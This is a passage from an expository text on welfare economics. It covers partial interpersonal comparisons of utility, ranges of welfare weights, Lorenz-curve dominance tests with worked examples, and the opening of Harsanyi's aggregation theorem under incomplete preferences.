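Fine also shows that giving more weight to worse-off people corresponds to greater aversion to satisfying the higher levels of people's preferences. Suppose we set y at 4 on A's scale instead of 3. A's step from the worst option to the middle one then counts for 4, and the step from the middle one to the best counts for only 2. If we adjust everyone's scale this way, the sum favours moving people up from their own worst options, much as extra weight for the worse-off would. Fine compares this with the measurement of income inequality, where aversion to inequality is equivalent to weights in favour of the poor. The parallel is limited because a rich person may also face their own worst option.

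Pivato's 2011 model covers both kinds of imprecision by ranking changes in welfare directly. One change is at least as large as another, whether they happen to the same person or to different people, if it is at least as large under every utility function in a given family. One social outcome then ranks at least as high as another if the sum of everyone's changes in moving to it is at least zero under every function. Using a smaller family extends the ranking.

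Pivato also shows that, under certain conditions, anyone who accepts a few axioms must accept every judgement this procedure yields when the family contains all utility functions compatible with the comparisons. The axioms require impartiality between people, consistency when changes are combined, and a stronger than usual Pareto principle, which concerns the size of gains as well as their direction. If everyone gains at least as much from one change as from another, the first must be at least as good for society, however well off people were to begin with. Those who think a small gain for someone in misery can matter more than a larger gain for someone comfortable would reject this principle, so the result is unlikely to persuade critics of the utilitarian sum.

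### Why a bounded rescaling is not a harmless one

Each of the standard assumptions, such as unit comparability, specifies which changes of scale are harmless. Roberts notes that the set of harmless changes must include making no change, the reverse of every change in the set, and the combined effect of any two made in succession. All possible utility profiles (lists of everyone's utility functions) then fall into separate classes, and the profiles in each class carry the same information.

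Partial comparability does not fit this scheme. Suppose we call a rescaling harmless if it changes the ratio between any two people's units by a factor of at most 2. Making no change is then harmless, and so is reversing any harmless rescaling. But doubling B's utilities is harmless, while doubling them twice multiplies them by 4, which exceeds the bound.

If we nevertheless required the ranking to stay the same under every such rescaling, we would lose comparability altogether. A gains 6 and B loses 2 in the move from s to x. The ranking would have to stay the same if B's loss doubled to 4, then if it doubled again to 8, and so on without limit. The ranking could then depend only on who gains and who loses.

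A smaller bound only requires more steps. With k = 1.01, about 70 successive changes are enough to double B's utilities. Requiring invariance under even slight rescaling therefore amounts to cardinal non-comparability, and Arrow's impossibility returns if the ranking must also be complete.

The intersection rule avoids this collapse because it starts from one reference profile and applies each weighting to it only once. With k = 2 and A's gain fixed at 6, B's loss of 2 may count for anything from 1 to 4, but never for 8. Even 4 is less than 6, so every admissible weighting favours x over s. An evaluator who used the same k but started from a loss of 4 would let the loss count for up to 8, and would leave x and s unranked. The rule allows this disagreement because the two evaluators hold different views about B.

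The choice of reference profile is a substantive judgement, because choosing scales on which equal weights are a sensible midpoint already involves a rough comparison of welfare. Someone who agrees with Robbins that such comparisons have no scientific basis will object to the midpoint as much as to the bound. Partial comparability lets us use less precise comparisons, but we still need some comparison to begin with.

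The evaluator's knowledge corresponds to a set of utility functions, and Roberts points out that such sets can overlap. Suppose a person prefers p to q, q to r, and r to t. If we also know that the step from q up to p is larger than the step from r up to q, the four utilities could be (10, 4, 1, 0) or (10, 4, 3, 0). If we know instead that the step from r up to q is larger than the step from t up to r, they could be (10, 4, 1, 0) or (10, 9, 3, 0). The numbers (10, 4, 1, 0) fit both cases, so we cannot tell from them which of the two facts we know. A rule for partial comparability therefore has to take the whole set as its input.

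Recent work often still treats comparability as all or nothing. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call people's utilities comparable precisely when they share a common unit. Such a unit exists if some systematic way of changing social states, such as adding t units of a good that everyone values equally, raises everyone's utility by exactly t. Their method has the advantage of deriving the unit from people's preferences instead of assuming it. But there may be more than one common unit, and different units generally lead to different utilitarian rankings. Caradonna and Raines leave the choice of unit to further economic or normative considerations. An evaluator who cannot make that choice could keep all the units that seem reasonable and accept only the rankings that hold under every one of them.

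The lack of a middle position also matters in applied work. Operators of electricity networks sometimes have to make households with solar panels supply less power, and must decide how to share the losses. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) discusses two extremes, full comparability and non-comparability. Full comparability is hard to justify for households without detailed evidence of what energy is worth to each customer, and non-comparability leads back to an impossibility result. If an operator had a reasonable reference scale for each household and could defend a bound of 2, it could rank any two plans for which the total gains from switching were at least twice the total losses.

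## Where the range of weights comes from

Sen left open where the weight set should come from. Pivato points out that later models of the same kind do too, since they take some system of rough comparisons as given and deal with how to aggregate it. An evaluator who uses a bound of k = 2 still has to explain why it is not 1.2 or 20.

### Ignorance, moral disagreement and indeterminacy

An evaluator may allow several weightings because some facts are unknown. For example, we may know that Ben's back pain is worse than Ann's but not how much worse. Evaluators who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whose gains should count for more, such as whether Ben's should because he is poorer. There may also be no exact fact about how two people's welfare compares. If Ann enjoys a quiet life and Ben an adventurous one, perhaps neither enjoys life more than the other, but they don't enjoy it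 equally either.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) distinguishes ignorance from indeterminacy in comparisons of well-being. On an "epistemological" reading, a true and complete ranking of people's well-being exists, but we do not know it and perhaps never could. On a "metaphysical" reading, no such ranking exists, and comparisons make sense only when the difference is unambiguous, as between great suffering and great happiness.

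The sources can combine. Suppose the evidence shows that a treatment does Ben between half and twice as much good as it does Ann. Evaluators also disagree about how much extra priority, if any, to give Ben, and the factors they propose range from 1 to 1.5. Ben's weight relative to Ann's then runs from 0.5 to 3. If a better study showed that the treatment helps both equally, the range would shrink to between 1 and 1.5, and further study of the treatment would not narrow it. Official estimates of how fast the value of money falls as income rises also mix facts with value judgements.

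Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information we have about the individuals.

Evaluators may also disagree about what well-being is. If it is happiness, a contented slave may be better off than a spoiled and self-pitying millionaire. Pivato notes that a more objective standard could reverse that ranking.

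One response to disagreement is to merge everyone's comparisons into a single set. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, shows that if people compare only levels and differences of welfare, the only method that meets a mild set of conditions is to adopt one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's. Merging is possible if people also compare ratios of welfare levels, which requires a meaningful zero. The intersection rule avoids the problem because it keeps all the comparisons instead of merging them.

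### Can choices reveal the weights?

Pivato lists Bezembinder and van Acker among the critics of Sen's model. In 1987 they related the model to a distinction between two kinds of measurement. One is representational measurement. Suppose Ann is choosing between flats that differ in size and quietness. Her choices show how much space she would give up for a quieter street, so we can assign numbers such that one flat has a higher total if and only if she prefers it. The weights on size and quietness come from her choices.

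In social choice, people take the place of size and quietness, but we can't observe the social preference beforehand because it is what we are trying to find. We can infer the social ranking from the weighted total but not the reverse, so we need the weights first. Bezembinder and van Acker call this factual measurement and conclude that Sen's partial comparability is solely of this kind.

The argument explains why the intersection rule cannot justify its own set of weights, but it does not show that the set must consist of facts. If the weights express a moral priority for Ben, they cannot be found by measuring his welfare.

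### Ranking combined states of mind and body

Pivato starts from an incomplete ranking of psychophysical states instead of a list of weights. A psychophysical state combines a psychological state (personality, mood, beliefs and desires) with a physical one (health, wealth and surroundings). "Ann's mind in Ann's circumstances" is one such state, and "Ben's mind in Ann's circumstances" is another.

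The 2009 paper imposes two conditions. First, comparisons between states with the same mind must follow that mind's own preferences. Second, for any state of Ann's, there must be some physical condition, possibly extreme, that would clearly leave Ben better off than Ann, and another that would clearly leave him worse off. All other pairs may remain unranked.

In Pivato's example of an easy comparison, Zara and her family and friends are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and his family and friends are suffering in a concentration camp. If Zara's and Juan's circumstances were roughly equal, we might be unable to say who was better off.

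Memory and anticipation are Pivato's main evidence that people can compare different minds. Someone who says "I enjoy playing the piano more now than I did as a teenager" is comparing two minds with different tastes and knowledge. People who save money expect their future selves to get more from it than they would now. Those who choose an education or a course of psychotherapy are choosing partly between the people they might become. They cannot settle such a choice by their present preferences if their later selves would prefer something else, so Pivato argues that they must compare the well-being of the two selves directly. If people can make these comparisons, they can plausibly make at least some between themselves and others.

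The last step is the weakest, because people remember their own past experiences, however imperfectly, but have no such access to anyone else's. A sceptic could therefore accept every comparison within a life and still reject those between lives. But the sceptic would need to explain why a teenager can be compared with the adult they become thirty years later, while two adults with very similar characters can't be compared with each other.

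Pivato (2010) also considers a model in which people judge accurately only minds similar to their own, and links these local judgements into a wider system. Applied to welfare weights, this idea would explain why comparisons between very different people are rough. If each link has an error of up to 10 per cent, the error over ten links could reach a factor of about 2.6.

A more obvious strategy would be to call one person better off than another whenever that person scores higher on every measure of quality of life. Pivato shows that a strategy based on several such criteria fails. One difficulty is that it can conflict with people's own preferences. Suppose we score income and health out of 10, and that Ann cares mainly about health and Ben mainly about income:

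- Ann prefers an income of 2 and health of 8 to an income of 9 and health of 3.
- With 9 and 3, Ann scores higher on both measures than Ben does with 8 and 2.
- Ben prefers 8 and 2 to 3 and 9.
- With 3 and 9, Ben scores higher on both measures than Ann does with 2 and 8.

Each step seems to move to a worse state, yet the last step returns to the original state. We must give up either some of the comparisons or some respect for people's preferences.

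### From rough comparisons to social rankings

Rough comparisons of gains limit the weights. Suppose one unit on Ann's scale is a year free of migraine, and one unit on Ben's is a year free of back pain. If we judge that two units for Ben are at least as large a gain as one for Ann, Ben's weight must be at least half of Ann's. If we also judge that two units for Ann are at least as large a gain as one for Ben, his weight can be at most twice hers, which gives k = 2. Further judgements of this kind can exclude more weightings.

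We can also express these judgements without numbers. According to Pivato, one interpretation of "moving from a to b is a greater gain than moving from c to d" is that an even chance of b or c is preferable to an even chance of a or d.

The approximate utilitarian ranking compares societies using a lottery that gives you an equal chance of becoming each member of a society, with that person's mind as well as circumstances. One society ranks at least as high as another if its lottery is at least as good in the incomplete ranking of personal prospects. In many cases, this means that its lottery must be at least as good according to every compatible utility function, as in Pivato's model of welfare gains.

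The approximate egalitarian ranking compares levels of welfare. Roughly, it ranks one society at least as high as another if each member of the first is at least as well off as somebody in the second. Suppose Zara is comfortable, Juan is in the camp, and a policy would give both of them modest but safe lives. Each would then be better off than Juan is in the camp, so the policy is an improvement. We need not know who would be better off afterwards, or how much Zara would lose. With complete comparisons of levels, this rule is the same as maximin.

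### Fixing the weights by convention

Some economists avoid a range of weights by using a convention to fix exact ones. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, describe an approach that calibrates people's utilities from their choices under risk and then aggregates them. The best-known convention scales everyone's utility to the same range, as in relative utilitarianism.

Suppose a scheme will pay Ann and Ben £0, £50 or £100 each. Ann is cautious and thinks a certain £50 is as good as a 90 per cent chance of £100. Ben likes to gamble and thinks the £50 is only as good as a 10 per cent chance of £100. Plan p pays each of them £50 for certain, while plan q offers a 40 per cent chance of £100 each and otherwise nothing. In the table, £0 has a utility of 0.

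| Convention | p: Ann | p: Ben | p: total | q: Ann | q: Ben | q: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 is worth 1 to each | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| £50 is worth 1 to each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 4 | 4.44 |

The first convention favours p and the second favours q. Both treat Ann and Ben alike, and neither uses evidence about how much they enjoy money.

Another convention scales each person's list of utilities to the same length. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) uses this scaling only to measure distances between preferences. With three candidates, for example, the scaled lists might be (0, 0.71, −0.71) for one voter and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79) for another. Replacing the first candidate with the second would raise the first voter's scaled utility by 0.71 and lower the second voter's by 0.35, but the paper rejects any comparison of these two numbers.

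A convention can determine a single set of weights. For example, *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives unique weights from individuals' preferences over lotteries alone. But these weights could still be wrong if we want them to reflect how much people gain.

A unit of welfare might instead be based on experience. *Welfare economics* defends interpersonal comparisons using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement a person can notice counts as one unit for everyone, we can add units across people. But someone who notices finer differences would then receive more units for what might otherwise be the same improvement.

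### Units derived from preferences

In their August 2026 paper, Caradonna and Raines show that several familiar conventions amount to different choices of a common unit. In the example, the unit can be a small shift of probability from one prize to another. A shift from £0 to £100 gives the equal-range convention, and a shift from £0 to £50 gives the other convention. A different kind of unit, which scales probabilities away from the worst prize, leads to the Nash social welfare function. This function multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, and favours q (0.16) over p (0.09).

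Caradonna and Raines prove that, for any sufficiently varied group of people with expected-utility preferences, every common unit is a shift, a scaling or a mixture of the two. This rules out many conventions but does not bound the weights. On the equal-range scales, if the unit may be any shift of probability towards higher prizes, Ben's weight can be anywhere from one-ninth to nine times Ann's. If the unit may be any shift that both would welcome, including some that move probability away from the highest prize, there is no limit, so for sums of expected utilities the intersection rule would give only the Pareto ranking.

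The choice of unit can also change how tax policies rank. Caradonna and Raines consider three households and two tax changes that raise the same revenue. When they measure welfare in a common unit, the first change does less harm than the second (a loss of 0.65 against 0.88). When they convert each household's welfare into money at fixed reference prices, the first does more harm (1.55 against 1.31). They reject the second calculation because the money measures in this case share no common unit. But in their own unit, an equal percentage increase in consumption counts equally for every household, so an extra pound counts for less in a richer household. Someone could dispute that weighting on moral grounds.

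Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, is more sceptical about several other recent models. He argues that, like one of Harsanyi's models, they do not enable us to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### Inferring the weights from social decisions

*Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Mononen, 2025) starts from society's preferences instead. It assumes that society already ranks lotteries over social outcomes, and that it values each lottery by the lowest weighted total that any weighting in a set would give it.

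Suppose an authority follows this rule and gives each of two people a weight between 1/3 and 2/3. When Ann is worse off than Ben, the lowest total gives her a weight of 2/3, so the authority would accept a loss of up to 2 units for Ben in exchange for a gain of 1 unit for Ann. When Ben is worse off, the rate is reversed. An observer can therefore see the authority's trade-offs change abruptly at the outcomes where it treats Ann and Ben as equally well off, and can work out the limits of the weight set from the rates on either side. If the observer had used a scale that tripled Ben's utilities, the change would occur where Ben's number was three times Ann's, so the observer could detect the mistake.

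A plain utilitarian authority would never change its rate in this way, so an observer could double Ben's utilities, halve his weight and explain the authority's decisions equally well. Mononen proves that the weights and the comparisons can be identified exactly when every transfer of utility between people would matter in some situation. Plain utilitarianism is the exception, and a range of weights makes the comparisons easier to observe.

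This result suggests a way to avoid Bezembinder and van Acker's argument, because it treats the social ranking as data. But it requires a society with complete preferences of a particular form, and its worst-case rule is not Sen's intersection rule. It also recovers only the weights that a society uses. If the authority neglects a minority, the recovered weights will reflect that neglect, and recovering them does not show that they are reasonable.

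### When people cannot rank their own lives

So far, we have mostly assumed that each person's own preferences are complete. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) tested this assumption with a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. Respondents compared their own lives with an imaginary one that had the best possible health and social relations but a lower income. The aim was to find each person's equivalent income, the income at which the two lives would be equally good.

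The first imaginary income was half the respondent's own, and each answer halved the remaining range, for up to ten rounds. Respondents could answer "Don't know", which ended the procedure. Suppose Eva earns €1,800 a month. She prefers the imaginary life at €900 but does not know whether she would prefer it at €450. Her equivalent income is then between €0 and €900.

Twenty-six per cent of respondents chose "Don't know" at least once. They took longer to give that answer than others took to give theirs. People in poorer health, whose lives differed more from the imaginary one, gave it more often. Burone and Decancq conclude that most of these respondents found the comparison difficult rather than answering carelessly. But people who found the questions unclear were also more likely to answer "Don't know", so some may not have understood the task.

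To rank everyone, we have to turn each range into a single number. Burone and Decancq use the Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound

Here α is a number from 0 to 1. Eva counts as having €0 if α is 0 and €900 if it is 1. She counts as worse off than Finn, whose equivalent income is known to be €400, when α is below about 0.44, and better off when it is above. Burone and Decancq derive the rule from four axioms, but one of them already requires a fixed rate of exchange between the two bounds. None of the axioms determines α.

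The choice between lower and upper bounds greatly changes who counts as worst off. Only 42 per cent of the worst-off tenth under the lower bounds are also in the worst-off tenth under the upper bounds (45 per cent in the paper's detailed results). Under the lower bounds, 65 per cent of the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know", and the group's average income was €1,606 a month. Under the upper bounds, 20 per cent had answered "Don't know", and the average income was €1,075. A seemingly cautious policy of assuming the worst about everyone can therefore direct help to people who are unsure about their preferences, at the expense of people who are clearly badly off.

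The survey method probably exaggerates this effect. Because the procedure stopped at the first "Don't know", nobody asked Eva about an income of €100. She might have been certain that her own life was better than that, which would have raised her lower bound.

We can also leave α open and apply the intersection rule to all its values. The rule then ranks about 88 per cent of pairs of respondents. It would rank more pairs with a narrower range, such as 0.25 to 0.5.

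Social decisions can still be definite when people's preferences are incomplete. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, considers people who cannot weigh different kinds of goods against each other, and a planner who can compare their gains within each kind. Suppose Ann and Ben cannot say how much food is worth a dose of medicine, but the planner judges that a given amount of either good benefits them equally, with diminishing returns. If the benefit from one good does not depend on the other, the best way to share 12 meals and 12 doses is to give each person six of each, whatever the relative value of food and medicine. The planner must supply the comparison between Ann and Ben, which Mandler treats as a normative judgement.

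## Rankings on which a whole family of welfare functions agrees

So far, each welfare weight has belonged to a particular person. A weight can also belong to a position in the distribution, such as that of the poorest person. We can then apply the intersection rule to different views about how much priority the worse-off deserve. The economist Anthony Atkinson published the central result of this kind in 1970, the same year as Sen's model.

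The approach assumes more than Sen's. The evaluator must be able to rank people from worst off to best off. Most applications also treat any two people with the same income as equally well off, which Robbins would have called a value judgement. The evaluator remains unsure only about how much inequality matters.

### Lorenz curves and total welfare

A Lorenz curve shows the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 per cent of people, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. The more equal the incomes, the higher the curve. Many economists instead summarise inequality in one number, such as the Gini coefficient, which is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the line of perfect equality. But different indices can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders. Beach and Davidson (2025) point out in *Empirically Implementing a Social Welfare Inference Framework* that every such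 index contains an implicit judgement about whose income matters most.

Atkinson considered welfare functions of the form

u(y₁) + u(y₂) + … + u(yₙ)

where yᵢ is person i's income and u is the same for everyone. The function u must be increasing and strictly concave, which means that each extra pound adds something, but less than the one before. Suppose that two distributions have the same total and the same number of people. Atkinson showed that one has higher welfare under every such function exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher.

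For example, incomes of (3, 4, 8) and (2, 4, 9) both add up to 15. The poorest person has 20 per cent of the total in the first and 13 per cent in the second, and the poorest two have 47 and 40 per cent. Moving one unit from the richest person to the poorest turns the second distribution into the first. This raises welfare whatever the exact shape of u, because the unit is worth more to the person with less. Whenever one Lorenz curve is higher in this way, a series of such transfers leads from the lower curve to the higher one. If the curves cross, some functions rank one distribution higher and some the other. For instance, some give almost no value to income above a certain level, so they rank whichever distribution does better below that level higher.

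Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call the result surprising because economists had mainly seen the Lorenz curve as a description of inequality, not as a basis for value judgements. They add that Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett showed in 1973 that the result does not require welfare to be a simple sum. Aaberge et al. (2017) recall that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969, and that Atkinson learned of them only after his own article had been accepted.

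Few real comparisons involve equal totals. In 1983, Anthony Shorrocks extended the result by multiplying the Lorenz curve by mean income, which gives the generalised Lorenz curve. In an example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, mean income is 25,000 rupees and the poorest 20 per cent of people receive 3 per cent of all income, so the generalised curve has a height of 750 rupees at the 20 per cent mark. One distribution's welfare is at least as high as another's under every increasing and concave u if and only if its generalised curve is at least as high at every point. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module from FAO, the United Nations' food agency, teaches policy analysts the test step by step.

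The Lorenz curve and the generalised Lorenz curve can move in opposite directions. If incomes rise from (2, 4, 6) to (3, 6, 12), the poorest person's share falls from 17 to 14 per cent, so the Lorenz curve is lower. But everyone has more, so the generalised curve is higher.

### Weights that never rise with income

We can reach the same test from a weight set. Sort three people from worst to best off, with incomes x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, and admit every set of non-negative weights that never rises along that order:

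w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0

Let X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₁ + x₂ and X₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ be the cumulative sums from the bottom. The weighted total is then

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ = (w₁ − w₂)X₁ + (w₂ − w₃)X₂ + w₃X₃

None of the multipliers on the right is negative, so if each cumulative sum is at least as large in one distribution as in another, the weighted total is too, whichever admissible weights we use. Conversely, the weights (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are admissible and give the totals X₁, X₂ and X₃. So if any cumulative sum is smaller in one distribution than in another, the weighted total is also smaller under the corresponding weights.

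Dividing the cumulative sums by the number of people gives the heights of the generalised Lorenz curve, so this is Shorrocks's test. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022), a paper on ranking algorithms, describes it as the Pareto ranking applied to points on the curve instead of to people. The test requires only one comparison of cumulative sums per person.

The table gives the cumulative sums for three distributions.

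| Incomes | Poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 8) | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| (2, 4, 9) | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| (3, 4, 6) | 3 | 7 | 13 |

The first distribution ranks above the second because its cumulative incomes of 3, 8 and 16 exceed the second's 2, 6 and 15. The richest person has less (8 instead of 9), but the middle person's gain of 1 carries at least as much weight as that loss, and the poorest person gains as well. A stricter test, rank dominance, requires at least as much income at every position. It corresponds to allowing all non-negative weights, including those that favour the rich, and it leaves this pair unranked.

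The cumulative sums are 3, 7 and 13 for (3, 4, 6) and 2, 6 and 15 for (2, 4, 9), so they cross. The weighted total of (3, 4, 6) minus that of (2, 4, 9) is w₁ − 3w₃. Evaluators who give the poorest person more than three times the weight of the richest therefore prefer (3, 4, 6), and those who give the poorest less than three times that weight prefer (2, 4, 9). The weight set includes weights of both kinds, so the pair is unranked.

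When a person with a high weight becomes the best-off, that weight passes to whoever is now worst off, whereas in Sen's model it stays with the same person.

### Households with different needs

A family with children needs more income than a single person to live equally well. *Income Distribution and Differences in Needs* (Atkinson and Bourguignon, 1987) acknowledges that some people therefore consider comparisons of income distributions meaningless. One solution is an equivalence scale, which might divide a family's income by 1.5 to make it comparable with a single person's. As *Welfare comparisons* explains, once we agree on a scale, we can apply the usual Lorenz tests to the converted incomes. But people may not agree on the scale.

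Atkinson and Bourguignon's approach requires agreement only on which types of household are needier. Suppose there are two types, families and single people, with the same number of each in both income distributions. An extra pound must be worth at least as much to a family as to a single person with the same income, and the difference in worth must not grow as income rises.

Under these conditions, we can split the value of a family's income into the value the same income would have for a single person and an extra amount for the family's needs. Total welfare is the first part added up over all households, plus the second part added up over families alone. Each part can be any increasing concave function of income. All the admissible welfare functions therefore agree exactly when one distribution passes the generalised Lorenz test against the other both among families and among all households.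 With more types of household, we start with the neediest type and repeat the test as we add each of the others in order of need.

Suppose plan A gives a family and a single person 5 units each, while plan B gives the family 6 and the single person 4. If we ignore differences in need, A ranks higher, because both plans total 10 units and A divides them evenly. The sequential test doesn't rank the plans, because the family has more in B but the poorest household has more in A.

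Many people would think B better, since a family needs more. The test cannot rank B above A because the admissible functions include one that ignores needs. Economists have since refined the method by putting lower and upper bounds on each type's needs. For example, we could require an extra pound to be worth at least as much to the family as to the single person whenever the family has no more than 1.5 times the single person's income. The one-unit transfer that turns A into B never takes the family above that ratio, so B now ranks higher. If the lower and upper bounds are equal, the method reduces to using an exact equivalence scale.

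### How many comparisons the test settles

Moore, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, reports results that Bishop, Formby and Thistle obtained from two international data sets. Rank dominance ordered about 75 to 78 per cent of the pairs of distributions, and the generalised Lorenz test ordered about 82 to 84 per cent. Most of these rankings therefore did not depend on a concern for equality, because one country was richer than the other at every position in the distribution.

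Among countries with more similar incomes, we would expect fewer pairs to be ranked and inequality to matter more. Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993), in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, compared ten western countries, which form 45 pairs. Rank dominance ordered just over half of the pairs, and the generalised Lorenz test ordered another 25 per cent. When they compared poverty, using only the lower part of each distribution, they could order up to 98 per cent.

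Beach and Davidson applied the tests to Canadian census data on incomes from 2000 to 2020. They derived standard errors for the mean income and income share of each group, such as the poorest tenth, to check whether differences between years were larger than chance would explain. Both women's and men's economic well-being improved significantly over the whole period. Inequality rose significantly from 2000 to 2015 and then fell. A broad family of welfare functions thus favoured the later distribution, even though inequality had grown for most of the period.

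Similar tests can work without income data. Jenkins (2020), in *Inequality comparisons with ordinal data*, used a version of the generalised Lorenz curve for answers on a life-satisfaction scale, where only the order of the answers has meaning. If two curves do not cross, every index in a whole class of inequality indices ranks the same distribution as more unequal. Comparisons of six countries produced a substantial number of these unanimous rankings.

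Dominance results are less reliable in small samples. A single badly estimated point, often at the very bottom of the distribution, can make two curves cross or hide a real crossing. Gunawan (2026), in *Flexible Bayesian Models for Time-Varying Income Distributions*, studied Aboriginal Australians and residents of the Australian Capital Territory, two groups with few respondents in each year of a national survey. The usual method estimates each year's distribution separately. Gunawan's models assume instead that the distribution changes gradually, so each year's estimate also draws on data from neighbouring years, and one version also allows larger jumps. In simulations, these models estimated the true distributions more accurately. In the survey data, they changed some conclusions about whether one year's distribution dominated another's. Some published rankings, and some failures to rank,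 may therefore reflect the statistical model as much as the incomes.

### Narrowing the family

Moore complains that the test leaves some of the most interesting cases unsettled. Bishop, Formby and Thistle found that Japan's distribution ranked above 16 others but could not be compared with nine. Often two distributions go unranked only because the test allows a weighting that hardly anyone would defend. For example, it cannot rank (2, 4, 9) against (1.99, 100, 100), because the poorest person has slightly less in the second. Preferring the first would require giving the poorest person more than 9,600 times the weight of the next-poorest.

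At the other extreme, the admissible weightings include equal weights, which give the plain total, so a distribution with a lower total can never rank higher, however equal it is. The test leaves (5, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 14) unranked because the second has one unit more in total. Moore concludes that generalised Lorenz dominance gives equality very little importance compared with total income. If the poorest person's weight had to be at least 1.25 times the richest person's, with the middle weight still in between, (5, 5, 5) would rank higher.

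We can exclude both extremes by restricting inequality aversion to a range. A common measure is the elasticity of marginal utility, ε, which sets how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. When a person's income doubles, another pound becomes half as valuable if ε is 1 and a quarter as valuable if ε is 2. Moore proposes an index with such a parameter, which equals the average income when ε is 0 and the geometric mean when ε is 1, and approaches the lowest income as ε grows without limit. The generalised mean has these properties, and the table shows its values for the pair that the Lorenz test could not rank.

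| ε | (3, 4, 6) | (2, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| 1 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.48 |
| No limit | 3 | 2 |

The order changes only once, at ε = 1, where the two distributions tie because the incomes in each have a product of 72. Evaluators whose ranges of ε do not overlap can therefore rank the pair in opposite orders. An evaluator who admits values from 1.2 to 2 ranks (3, 4, 6) higher, and one who admits values from 0.5 to 0.9 ranks (2, 4, 9) higher. A range from 0.5 to 1.5 leaves the pair unranked.

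Another restriction is "transfer sensitivity", which Beach and Davidson describe as the principle that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person does more good when both have low incomes. Take incomes of (1, 5, 6) and move one unit from the middle person to the poorest, which gives (2, 4, 6). Then move one unit from the middle person to the richest, which gives (2, 3, 7). The second step is the reverse of the first, but between people who are each two units richer, so under this principle it does less harm than the first did good. We can therefore rank (2, 3, 7) above (1, 5, 6), although their Lorenz curves cross. Shorrocks and James Foster found in 1987 that this principle significantly increased the share of real distributions that could be ranked.

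A third method applies when Lorenz curves barely cross. According to *Almost Dominance* (2023), Buhong Zheng proposed in 2018 that one distribution "almost" dominates another if its Lorenz curve is higher nearly everywhere. A coefficient measures how far the pair falls short of full dominance, and the smaller it is, the more welfare functions favour the nearly dominant distribution. The evaluator still has to choose the largest acceptable coefficient.

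Moore notes that some economists would leave these choices to policy analysts and decision-makers and regard the gaps in the ranking as appropriate. Moore replies that an index with an explicit parameter at least shows how the choice affects the result. For (3, 4, 6) and (2, 4, 9), an analyst can report that the ranking depends on whether ε is above or below 1, without choosing a value.

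## What Harsanyi's theorem becomes when preferences are incomplete

Sen's rule requires weighted sums of welfare to agree, but an evaluator could require agreement among other formulas, such as sums of square roots. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for weighted sums, based on how people and societies should choose under risk. His original argument assumes that everyone's preferences are complete.

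### The theorem for complete preferences

A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility theory if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions:

- Independence: p is at least as good as q if and only if a given chance of p, with r otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of q, with r otherwise.
- Continuity: if p is strictly better than q, a sufficiently small change in the probabilities does not reverse this.

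We can then describe the preferences with a utility function. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, is at least as high.

Harsanyi assumed that every individual's preferences satisfy this theory, and that society's do too. He also assumed a Pareto condition: if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does society. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

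u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + c

where none of the weights θ is negative and the constant c makes no difference to the ranking.

To see why, suppose the status quo is worth 0 to Ann, to Ben and to society. Option x is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, option y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and society values x at 2 and y at 3. A third option, z, is worth 0.5 to each of them. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y, so society must be indifferent too. It values the coin toss at 2.5, so it must also value z at 2.5, which is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5. By the same reasoning, society's value for every other option is twice Ann's utility plus three times Ben's.

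The weights of 2 and 3 came from society's values for x and y, which the example assumed. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi showed that social welfare must be a weighted sum but did not identify the weights.

Harsanyi then added comparisons between people and a requirement of impartiality, which lead to an unweighted sum. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, call this result the "utilitarian theorem" and the earlier one about weighted sums the "social aggregation theorem". Sen and the economist John Weymark objected to a utilitarian reading of either result, because the utility functions describe choices between gambles and may not measure how much welfare people have.

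### Describing an incomplete preference with several utility functions

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives two reasons for dropping completeness. People may be unable to rank some options, and a planner may know only part of their ranking even if they can rank them all.

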